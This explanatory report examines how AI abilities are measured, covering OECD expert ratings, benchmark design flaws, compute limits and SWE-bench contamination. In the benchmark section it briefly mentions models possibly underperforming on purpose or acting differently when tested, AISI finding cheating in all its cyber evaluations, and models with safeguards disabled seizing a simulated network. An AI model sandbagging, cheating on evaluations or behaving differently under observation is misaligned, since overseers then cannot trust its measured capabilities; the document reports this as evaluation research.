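The weighted rule is therefore stricter than it looks. If nine cautious experts each choose either 75% or 0%, eight must choose 75% for the item to reach two-thirds. An item can fall short because the experts disagree or because they agree without being sure, and readers can't tell which from the totals. The table shows how many items reached each kind of majority in the OECD's ratings.

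| Counting rule | Literacy, simple majority (of 57) | Literacy, two-thirds (of 57) | Numeracy, simple majority (of 56) | Numeracy, two-thirds (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or No, Maybe left out | 54 | 48 | 53 | 18 |
| Weighted by confidence, Maybe left out | 53 | 30 | 42 | 3 |
| Weighted, Maybe as half a Yes | 54 | 42 | 48 | 8 |

Even on the most generous count, two-thirds of the experts agreed on only 18 of the 56 numeracy items. Yet the overall scores hardly changed between counting rules, at 80%, 81% and 83% in literacy and 66%, 67% and 73% in numeracy. This stability is a little misleading because the rules also change which items count. The weighted numeracy score of 67%, for example, leaves out a quarter of the test.

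On an average literacy item, 78% of the experts who said Yes or No agreed with the majority, compared with 62% on an average numeracy item. About 13 of the 15 experts gave a Yes or No on a typical numeracy item, and if 13 people voted by tossing coins, the larger side would still have about 61% of the votes on average. The experts' majority vote was therefore probably not much better than chance at predicting which numeracy items AI could answer. The experts were not guessing, though, since many of them were very consistent from one item to the next.

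The OECD could instead have averaged the ratings, as it did in its original report on the pilot. The invented item would then score 59%. Averages use every expert's rating and do not change abruptly when one expert changes their answer. The apparent decline in numeracy at Level 3 and above was also smaller with this method. However, an average rating measures the experts' confidence, so it is not comparable with a person's test score. An item on which half the experts answer 0% and half answer 100% also gets the same average as one on which everyone answers Maybe.

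### Experts who imagined different systems

Vasile Rus, a specialist in language processing at the University of Memphis, took part in both years. His numeracy ratings averaged 70% in 2016 but only 2% in 2021. He explained the drop by saying that in 2021 he had assumed a much more general system. For literacy, he said that the system should perform the tasks as flexibly as people do.

Four of the other five returning experts raised their numeracy ratings: Kenneth Forbus from 51% to 98%, Arthur Graesser from 21% to 59%, Ernest Davis from 19% to 48% and Jim Spohrer from 91% to 98%. Jerry Hobbs lowered his from 98% to 95%. The average for these five rose from 56% to 80%. With Rus included, it rose only from 58% to 67%, because of Rus's new reading of the instructions.

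A majority vote is less sensitive to one extreme rater. By that method, the share of Level 3 numeracy questions that the six returning experts thought AI could answer rose from 54% to 93%. The full panel's score therefore fell largely because it compared two different groups of people. The OECD adds that the 2016 panel may have been too optimistic, because little research then existed on such problems.

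Rus's change of mind is unusually well documented, but the same difference in interpretation divided the rest of the panel. One numeracy item shows a salesperson's mileage log and asks how much the employer owes for the last trip. The test-taker has to multiply the miles by a rate and add a fixed daily amount. Some experts gave AI a high rating on this item, arguing that a team could train a question-answering system on enough similar tables. Others gave it a low rating. They agreed that a team could probably solve this one item, but doubted that anyone could build a single system to handle it and all the other numeracy questions, which include maps, graphs and pictures.

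The instructions supported the second group's interpretation, since they told experts to imagine one system for all the literacy questions and one for all the numeracy questions. But researchers at the time usually built and tested systems for narrow tasks, and some experts rated each question, or each type of question, as a separate problem. Even those who imagined a single system could disagree about whether it had to answer only the 56 questions or also similar ones not on the test.

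The experts also disagreed about some of the literacy items. Those who thought a system could find an answer by matching words in the question with words in the text gave higher ratings than those who thought it would have to interpret the meaning. The panel split evenly over an item with two bar charts. The optimists said a system could learn to read such charts from enough examples. The pessimists replied that no general system could yet handle text, arithmetic and images together, and that building one would take breakthroughs well beyond a budget of USD 1 million. The literacy test had fewer such items, which is probably one reason the panel agreed more about it.

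The systems the experts had in mind for numeracy partly explain their ratings. One optimist proposed a separate system for each type of question, with a program to send each question to the right system. This was feasible with enough training data, but small changes to the questions might make it fail. An expert who gave middling ratings would have built components for language, images, analogies and problem solving. Some of the experts who gave low ratings imagined a single model that learned from many tasks and formats at once, and such models were still at an early stage in 2021.

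### Clearer instructions for the specialists

The OECD tried to remove the ambiguity before the four specialists in mathematical reasoning began work. It gave them a description of what the numeracy test measures and nine example questions, then asked them to describe one system that could do the whole test. It also replaced the limit of USD 1 million, which experts had called unrealistic, with an effort the size of a major commercial project.

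The four experts found the task clear but still disagreed. One rated AI very low, one gave mostly high ratings, and the other two were in between. The standard deviation of their ratings was 24 points, down from 35 but well above those for literacy and science.

This time the ratings diverged because the instructions allowed for a year of development. Since the first round, researchers had released several language models adapted for quantitative problems, including Google's Minerva, and the large laboratories were working on models that could handle both images and text. Three specialists reasoned that a team starting then would succeed within a year, so they gave middling to high ratings. The fourth rated the techniques available that September, which could not yet pass the test, but agreed that AI would probably be able to pass within a year. All four seem to have held much the same view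 of the technology. In a field moving this quickly, allowing a year of preparation can change an answer from No to Yes. The OECD concluded that it should shorten the period in the instructions.

### Whether more experts would help

In 2022 the OECD tried a larger panel, using 20 published science questions from PISA. Twelve of its core experts received the questions in advance, rated them, and then discussed the results online. The OECD also contacted 189 other people, of whom 63 expressed interest and 33 completed the survey, working alone and without seeing the questions beforehand.

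The OECD approached 170 experienced computer scientists, mostly on the recommendation of its core experts, but only 18 completed the survey. The other 15 participants were graduate students, whom it paid EUR 250 each. Baret and colleagues describe an experiment with the 44 experienced experts who had replied to the first email. The OECD randomly offered them EUR 800, co-authorship of a future report, both, or nothing. More than half of those offered only the money completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. The completion rate was highest among those offered both. Participants said their main motive was interest in the assessment.

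The two panels gave fairly similar ratings. On easy questions, the core experts' average confidence was 78% and the larger group's was 73%. The figures were 62% and 53% on medium questions, and 56% and 45% on hard ones. The OECD concluded that more experts "do not add value to the results" and decided to rely on small groups of people it already knew.

That was a reasonable decision about cost, but the comparison does not show that the two panels were interchangeable. The larger group was less confident at every level, and the gap grew from 5 points on the easy questions to 11 on the hard ones. This could reflect the number of students, the lack of preparation or chance. The experts' average ratings in the science study had a standard deviation of roughly 16 points, so the standard error of the average would be about 4.6 points for a panel of 12 and 2.8 for a panel of 33. Nearly tripling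 the panel makes the average somewhat more precise, but it does not correct misunderstandings or gaps in knowledge that many of the experts share. The OECD later got some evidence on whether either panel was right by comparing the ratings with GPT-3.5's actual answers.

### Agreement in discussion but not in the ratings

Most of the numeracy dispute disappeared in the meetings, where experts could say which kind of AI system they meant. Optimists and pessimists both thought that a team could pass the test by building a set of narrow systems, and that an AI with general mathematical ability was still out of reach. But the rating form had room for only one number, so experts who agreed could give very different ratings. For example, two experts might both give a narrow system a 95% chance of answering the mileage question and a general system a 5% chance. Their ratings would be 90 points apart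 if one rated the narrow system and the other the general one.

The Delphi method should have allowed for this, since the experts could change their ratings after the meeting, but none of the first 11 did. They had 113 questions to go back through, and Baret and colleagues suggest that they felt they had already corrected themselves by explaining in the meeting how they would change their answers. Later studies dropped the option. The published numbers are therefore the ratings experts gave before they had worked out what the questions meant.

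Reporting the discussion instead of the ratings would not solve the problem, because people can agree that "AI is close to solving this test" while having different ideas of what "close" means. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* warns against relying only on words to express uncertainty. It also raises the question of when it makes sense to combine experts' judgements at all. Here it would probably have been better to ask for two ratings, one for a system built for the test and another for a system that could also answer similar questions. Each could then have had its own average, and any remaining disagreement would have been about AI rather than about what the question meant.

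### The move to direct measures

The OECD wanted ratings it could repeat every few years, but doubted it could keep recruiting and paying experts, even in small groups. The experts also disagreed partly because they knew different benchmark results, so collecting those results directly would give everyone the same evidence.

Experts remained involved to interpret the results. The OECD also kept the option of asking them to rate AI on tasks without benchmarks, including tasks that researchers have neglected because they have little commercial value.

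Ratings may be least dependable for tasks that hardly anyone has tried to automate. The 2021 panel found literacy easier to rate because the questions resembled established benchmarks, such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which systems answer questions about a passage of text. It struggled with numeracy, where researchers had done less work and the problems they usually studied looked different from those in the adult survey. The four specialists in mathematical reasoning found the numeracy test easier to assess, so choosing people with the right narrow expertise may help, but there may be no such people for tasks that have received little research.

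## What a benchmark score shows

The OECD turned to benchmark results partly so that all its experts would have the same evidence. But a score also depends on the judgement of the people who choose the items, decide how the system may work on them, write the marking rule and pick the number to publish. Each of these choices can change the score by several points, and some change it far more.

SWE-bench Verified is a good example because OpenAI created it in 2024 and later explained in detail what was wrong with it. It has 500 programming tasks, each based on a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source projects. The system gets the report or request, along with the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve it. Hidden tests then check that the change works and has not broken anything else. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures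 frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026.

### Choosing the items

The items in a benchmark are a sample of all the items its makers could have used. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences and found that only 17.1% selected any items at random. Another 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain, and 27.0% relied partly on them.

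Benchmark questions chosen for convenience may be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. AI researchers often use questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a good AIME score would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers.

Some benchmark makers choose questions that current systems get wrong. By early 2025, leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice academic questions, and researchers wanted a harder test. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 questions from specialists in dozens of subjects for *Humanity's Last Exam*. They first tried each question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Reviewers then checked the remaining questions.

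The first scores were therefore low by design. *ReThinker* (2026) puts GPT-4 and Claude 3 below 10%, and the later Grok 4 at about 25%. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reported in February 2026 that the top score on the public leaderboard was about 38%. GPT-6 Astra and other stronger models have come out since, so the best score is probably well above that now.

This kind of selection can also exaggerate early progress. Suppose two equally good models each answer 60 of 100 candidate questions correctly, and 52 of these are the same questions. If the organisers use the first model as their filter, they remove the 60 questions it answered correctly. The first model then scores 0% on the remaining 40, while the second gets 8 right and scores 20%, although it is no better. This effect may account for some of the early rise on Humanity's Last Exam, but it is unlikely to explain a rise to 38%. The later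 gains are stronger evidence that models have improved than the first scores were that models were weak.

Phan and colleagues also found that the models' confidence typically exceeded their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. The filter probably accounts for part of this gap. If a model gives each of its answers 80% confidence and gets 80% of them right, its confidence matches its accuracy. Once the organisers remove the questions it answered correctly, its confidence in its other answers will still be 80%, but its accuracy will be zero.

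### Sampling error

Even a randomly chosen set of items may be a little easier or harder than the larger set it came from. If a system gets a share *p* of *n* items right, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 80% on 500 items, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the score is 80% give or take 3.5 points.

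Shorter tests are much less precise. If a system scored 66% on the 56 numeracy items in the OECD's adult survey, the standard error would be 6.3 points and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 54% to 78%. That range includes the 74% expected of an adult at Level 3 and barely excludes the 52% expected at Level 2.

When two systems are tested on separate sets of items, the difference between their scores is less certain than either score. If they scored 80% and 82% on 500 items each, the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points, so the two-point gap could easily be chance. Giving both systems the same items can reduce this error. If only the first system is right on 20 of the 500 items and only the second is right on 30, the gap is still two points, but its standard error falls to 1.4 points. This calculation requires each system's results on individual items, not just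 the two published percentages.

The formula assumes that the items are independent. In SWE-bench Verified, all 500 tasks come from 12 projects, and a model that knows one project well may do better on all the tasks from it. When items come in groups of *m* and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). With groups of five and a correlation of 0.25, the factor is √2, which widens the margin from 3.5 points to about 5. The correlation in SWE-bench Verified could be higher or lower, but the simple formula probably gives too narrow a margin.

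The formula also applies only when generalising from these items to similar ones. Someone who wants to know how a system does on exactly these 500 tasks can ignore it, but still has to allow for the system's answers varying between runs. A larger sample does not correct for a bad choice of items. With 50,000 calculator-free questions, the standard error would be tiny, but the score would still be little evidence of how well the system does arithmetic with large numbers.

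### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Its items are school word problems, and an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the key. A high score shows that a model can reason mathematically in general only if school word problems are a good stand-in for that ability.

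Bean and colleagues had 29 specialists examine how 445 benchmarks linked their scores to what they were meant to measure. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the articles describing the benchmarks presented any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

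These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out newer tests, including many that developers and governments now use. But the shortcomings are common enough that a benchmark's name is not a reliable description of what it measures.

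A benchmark can lack validity if it also requires a skill it isn't meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a particular format, and a model that can solve the problem may still get the format wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend testing these skills separately, or letting the model try again when only the format was wrong.

Researchers can also check validity by comparing benchmarks with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two conditions that psychologists use. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If models that do well on one mathematics benchmark also do well on others, those benchmarks may all be measuring mathematical ability. But if the same models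 do equally well on tests of law and poetry, the mathematics benchmarks may mostly be measuring something more general, such as how large or recent a model is.

### Running the system

The score also depends on how much work the system may do on each item. A tester usually limits the time, the number of steps or the number of tokens, which are the fragments of text that language models read and write. If a model reaches the limit before it finishes, the tester counts the item as wrong.

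The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, measured how much these limits matter in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It ran six models on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. Published evaluations typically allow about 64,000 tokens for a question from Humanity's Last Exam and 1 million for a problem from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. AISI allowed 5 million and 10 million, respectively. When a model's record of its work grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could also submit up to 999 answers to the same item.

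Letting models submit more than once raised scores on every benchmark. Larger token limits helped a good deal on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, though the limit for Humanity's Last Exam was 5 million.

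Some of the samples were small. Only 12 problems came from FrontierMath, so solving one more adds over 8 points to a single run's score. But AISI found the same pattern on a larger set of cybersecurity tasks. Models solved about 8% of these tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and would have appeared unable to do them with a lower token limit. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens.

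AISI also estimates how long a task models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. On its cybersecurity tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the task length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so AI seemed to be improving faster at the higher limit, with a trend about 60% steeper across the past year's models.

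Extra tokens do not always help. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual token limit. AISI suggests that models gain most from extra tokens when they can check their own work, for instance by running a program they have written, and gain little without feedback on whether they are right.

Repeated attempts have a similar limitation. If each attempt at a problem has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Five answers are useful to someone who can recognise the right one, as a programmer often can by running the code, but may be little better than one answer to someone who cannot. McFadyen and colleagues therefore tested the models both with and without being told whether an answer was correct. The feedback made the most difference on Humanity's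 Last Exam and on SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark. A score that depends on this feedback is little evidence of how well the model will do for a user who has no answer key.

With that exception, better tools, higher limits and more attempts mostly reveal abilities that a more limited test would have missed. If a model's score is still rising when it reaches the limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do, just as repeated failures with one prompt do not rule out success with another. A model might also underperform on purpose, or recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.

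### Set-ups that flatter the system

Testers can also make a task too easy. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had stronger protection than the institute's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of its research section without human help. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict what the models will do in cybersecurity.

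*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The models had some advantages they would not normally have against a well-defended company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a setup error let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for the attack and responding to it. The network was also small and had no real users.

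Twelve successes out of 12 imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 78%, but only under these conditions. The rate could be much lower if the setup error were corrected and defenders were active. The error did not make the task trivial, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, presumably with the same access. AISI also thought better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. The models might therefore do better or worse than this against a real company's network, but the difference between the old and new models is still informative.

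Cheating can also make a system look better than it is. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. So, at least when the result matters, testers need to check how a system reached its answers as well as how many it got right.

### Marking the answers

Most benchmarks have simple marking rules. Of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% marked at least some answers by exact match with the key, and 17% used a language model to judge at least some of them. Exact matching is easy and consistent, but it marks down correct answers in an unexpected form. If the key is wrong, it also marks down correct answers in the expected form, as would happen with the Spanish key for the turbine question, which appears to contain a misprint.

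Programming benchmarks have a similar problem with their tests. OpenAI took the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. It found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests were so narrow that they rejected working solutions. One task, for example, was to make a program recognise a particular kind of label in code. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description didn't mention, so a working solution that used another name would fail.

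In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. The original programmer had often fixed several problems at once, and the tests checked all of them, but the task description mentioned only one. A model that followed the description exactly would fail.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, which are much more likely to be faulty than the rest. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If these were all impossible and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score 83.6%. The best score in February 2026 was 80.9%, which would leave only 2.7 points for improvement, so that score doesn't show that models still failed a fifth of ordinary programming tasks.

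OpenAI had already tried to remove such faults when it built SWE-bench Verified. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, and OpenAI kept only 500. People noticed many of the remaining faults only once models were good enough that their failures looked suspicious. Newer benchmarks with harder items may well have faults that nobody has found yet.

### Contamination and saturation

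Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes test items or their answers. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench Verified because the software projects and their original fixes are public, and AI developers commonly train on such material.

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. One of these required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had introduced a setting of that name around the relevant version. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about the same as the six-point rise in the best score over the previous six months. The full effect of contamination might be smaller than six points, because some of these successes may have been good guesses, or larger, because contamination could also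 have helped with tasks that were not faulty.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had seen the answers and might have given them away, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. This shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks during training, but not how many points this added to their scores.

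OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro for now, after finding less contamination there and no model that could reproduce a complete fix. It also favours tests that specialists write privately. Private questions are less likely to get into training data, but outsiders cannot check them for faults, which seems a real drawback after the experience with SWE-bench Verified. Phan and colleagues published 2,500 questions for Humanity's Last Exam and kept a separate private set. If a model does much better on the public questions than on similar private ones, it has probably learned some of the answers.

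A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so high that it can no longer be used to distinguish them. This can happen well below 100% if the answer key contains errors. On a test where a perfect system would score 84%, the difference between models at 80% and 82% reflects little more than chance and memorization of training data. MMLU became saturated when leading models passed 90%.

Researchers usually respond by writing harder items, which brings back the problem of selection. Scores drop on the new benchmark even though AI has not become worse. The new items also tend to be further from everyday work. Someone following only the most fashionable benchmark will therefore keep seeing low scores that rise quickly, and may not notice how many ordinary tasks AI can already do.

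### Reporting the result

Researchers often publish benchmark scores without the information readers need to interpret them. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and about a third included a human baseline. Without these, it is hard to tell whether a two-point lead is more than chance or whether 80% is good by human standards.

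The same benchmark name may refer to different tests. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, some with images, but the version described in *ReThinker* has 2,158 text-only questions, and McFadyen and colleagues used up to 100 questions after removing the multiple-choice ones. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation runs 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and in February 2026 it substantially upgraded the software through which models work on them. A model tested before the upgrade may score lower than an equally good one tested after it.

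McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve that shows how the score changes with the amount of computing, and comparing models only at the same amount. Someone worried about a well-funded attacker would look at the high-compute end of the curve, while a small business would care more about what the model can do cheaply. The main drawback is that long runs are expensive. AISI is trying to predict their results from shorter ones.

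### Combining scores on one scale

No single benchmark is useful for long. In 2026, a test that could distinguish the models of 2023 would be too easy, and a test that can distinguish today's models would have given those earlier ones scores near zero. Item response theory can also compare systems that took different tests. For this it helps to put ability and difficulty on the same scale, so that the formula becomes

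P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A system's ability is θ, an item's difficulty is *b*, and *a* measures how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. If θ equals *b*, the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* = 1 and θ is one unit above *b*, the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%.

Epoch AI applies this formula to whole benchmarks, treating a model's expected score on a benchmark like the probability of getting an item right. The result, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The index uses models that have taken both an easy and a hard benchmark to estimate how much harder the second one is, so it can compare a model that took only the easy one with a model that took only the hard one. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

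The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to them. Its examples include ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but *a* is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. For a model at 150, the expected score on WeirdML is 1/(1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)), or 59%. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for 140 and 150, and the formula's results for two higher values.

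| Position on the index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |
| 180 | 94% | over 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models at 140 and 150 on Epoch AI's index very well, but barely separates those at 170 and 180. WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a wider range. The index can keep rising after ARC-AGI is saturated, as long as models also take harder tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are little help in placing it on the scale.

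The index is good for comparing the general strength of models and for following progress over several years. Its 90% credible intervals show when two models are too close to rank. It can also give a rough estimate of a model's score on a benchmark it has not been tested on, though the model may be unusually good or bad at that kind of task.

The meaning of a given number of points is less clear. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The statistical model's assumptions determine the size of the steps. An increase of 10 points changes the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale, but it may not have the same effect on a model's usefulness at work. Epoch AI itself calls a value on the index "an abstract number" and provides curves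 for converting it back into benchmark scores.

A single scale also assumes that models differ mainly in one general ability. This seems a reasonable approximation when comparing models, but it works badly when comparing them with people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single difficulty value suits both. The post tries giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one.

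The index also has many of the faults of the benchmarks it uses. A model's position may be too high if its training data contain the answers to several benchmarks, or too low if testers set tight limits. The credible intervals reflect how much a model's scores vary around the fitted curves, so they will not reveal an error that affects most of the benchmarks in the same direction. The index cannot cover work for which nobody has built a benchmark.

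## Expert estimates checked against measured results

Experts' track record on tasks that were later tested helps show how far to trust their judgement on work that has no benchmark. An expert who says that AI will pass a test in 2030 can be wrong about how good AI already is, how fast it will improve, or how hard the test is. The date alone does not show which of these the expert got wrong, and only the first is strictly a mistake about what AI can do now.

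### GPT-3.5 on the PISA science questions

In 2023 the OECD compared its experts' ratings of current AI with GPT-3.5's answers to questions from PISA. It commissioned AI researchers to run the model on the questions, which included 16 of the 20 science questions the experts had rated in 2022. OpenAI had released the model in March 2022, before the experts gave their ratings, so the ratings did not require forecasting. GPT-3.5 answered 12 of the 16 correctly.

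The experts' average confidence was above 50% for 11 of the 12 questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly and 47% for the other. For the four questions it got wrong, the average was below 50% on two and above 50% on the other two, at 55% and 62%. With 50% as the cutoff, the experts' average matched GPT-3.5's result on 13 of the 16 questions. The OECD concluded that experts can correctly assess what current AI can do, though they are unsure about many things.

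The experts were right on 13 of the 16 questions, but always predicting that GPT-3.5 would succeed would have been right on 12. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' success rate runs from about 57% to 93%. They probably did better than a coin toss, but these results don't show whether they did better than always predicting success. At the same success rate, it would take roughly 150 questions for the interval to exclude the 75% that always predicting success would have scored.

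The experts' predictions of failure are more informative. They expected AI to fail three of the 16 questions, and GPT-3.5 failed two of those. Someone who picked three questions at random would include at least two of GPT-3.5's four failures about 14% of the time, so this is weak evidence of skill. The experts were also right that AI would do worse on harder questions, since GPT-3.5 solved every question at the two lowest difficulty levels and missed some at higher levels. But PISA publishes these levels, so anyone could have used them to make the same prediction.

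In the experts' favour, all three of their mistakes were on questions they had rated close to 50%, and two may not have been mistakes. The OECD had asked what a team could achieve by adapting existing techniques to the test, so the failure of GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, does not show that an adapted system would also have failed. Only the question rated at 47% is a clear mistake, because an existing model could already answer it. Overall, the experts seem to have been a little too cautious. Their average confidence across all 20 questions was 61%, while GPT-3.5 solved 75% of the 16 it tried, and the later GPT model that Schleicher dates to March 2023 got 85% on the OECD's science tasks.

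So the OECD's conclusion is reasonable for this test but doesn't extend far beyond it. The questions were mostly text, and answering questions about text was one of the best-studied problems in AI. A stronger check would use questions that the best current system gets wrong about half the time, so that experts could not score well by always saying that AI can answer them.

### The virology test

Experts' forecasts were much less accurate for a test of practical knowledge in virology. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts. One question was when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting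 laboratory experiments. Most participants thought this would happen after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then tested this and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025.

Whether this was a mistake about AI at the time depends on which models existed when the participants answered. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it to the public in April 2025. The institute says that models reached some of the capabilities in the months after the survey, so the participants presumably answered before they could use o3. Earlier public models were weaker, but they had overtaken individual virologists on this test many months before anyone measured it. So AI may have been close to the level of the top team at the time of the survey.

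The experts who answered "after 2030" probably misjudged what AI could already do as well as how fast it would improve, since they expected a wait of at least five years and it took a few months. Their answer was a wrong forecast, not a wrong statement about existing systems, but the institute also describes them as underestimating current capabilities.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the researchers measured the teams only after seeing the forecasts, so the participants could not have looked up the answer. They had to guess how well both AI and the virologists would do, and could have been wrong about either. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, compared with 43.8% for o3. Anyone who assumed that specialists would get most of the questions right would have greatly overestimated the score AI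 needed to match them.

The same experts had tied their estimates of danger to this test. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Now that o3 has passed the test, their estimates, taken literally, imply the higher figure. But they chose 1.5% when they thought the test was very difficult, so they might reasonably give a lower figure now. On learning of o3's result, some would probably conclude that AI is more dangerous than they had thought, and others that the test is a weaker sign of danger.

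### Forecasts made in 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The answers to 38 of the 172 questions are now known. Three of these were about the AI benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and MMLU. Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that the experts and the superforecasters gave to these outcomes, taken from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

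| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A person who gives something a 21% chance has not made a mistake just because it happens. But both groups thought each of the four results unlikely, and all four happened. If the four had been independent, the chance of all of them happening would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. They were not independent, since rapid improvement in language models drove all of them, so it is fairer to count them as one or two surprises. Even so, the superforecasters were clearly too confident that progress would be slow.

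The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other continuing the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change would have worked very badly for the AI benchmarks, while continuing the trend would presumably have done better. The median of the group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

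### Forecasts for the end of 2025

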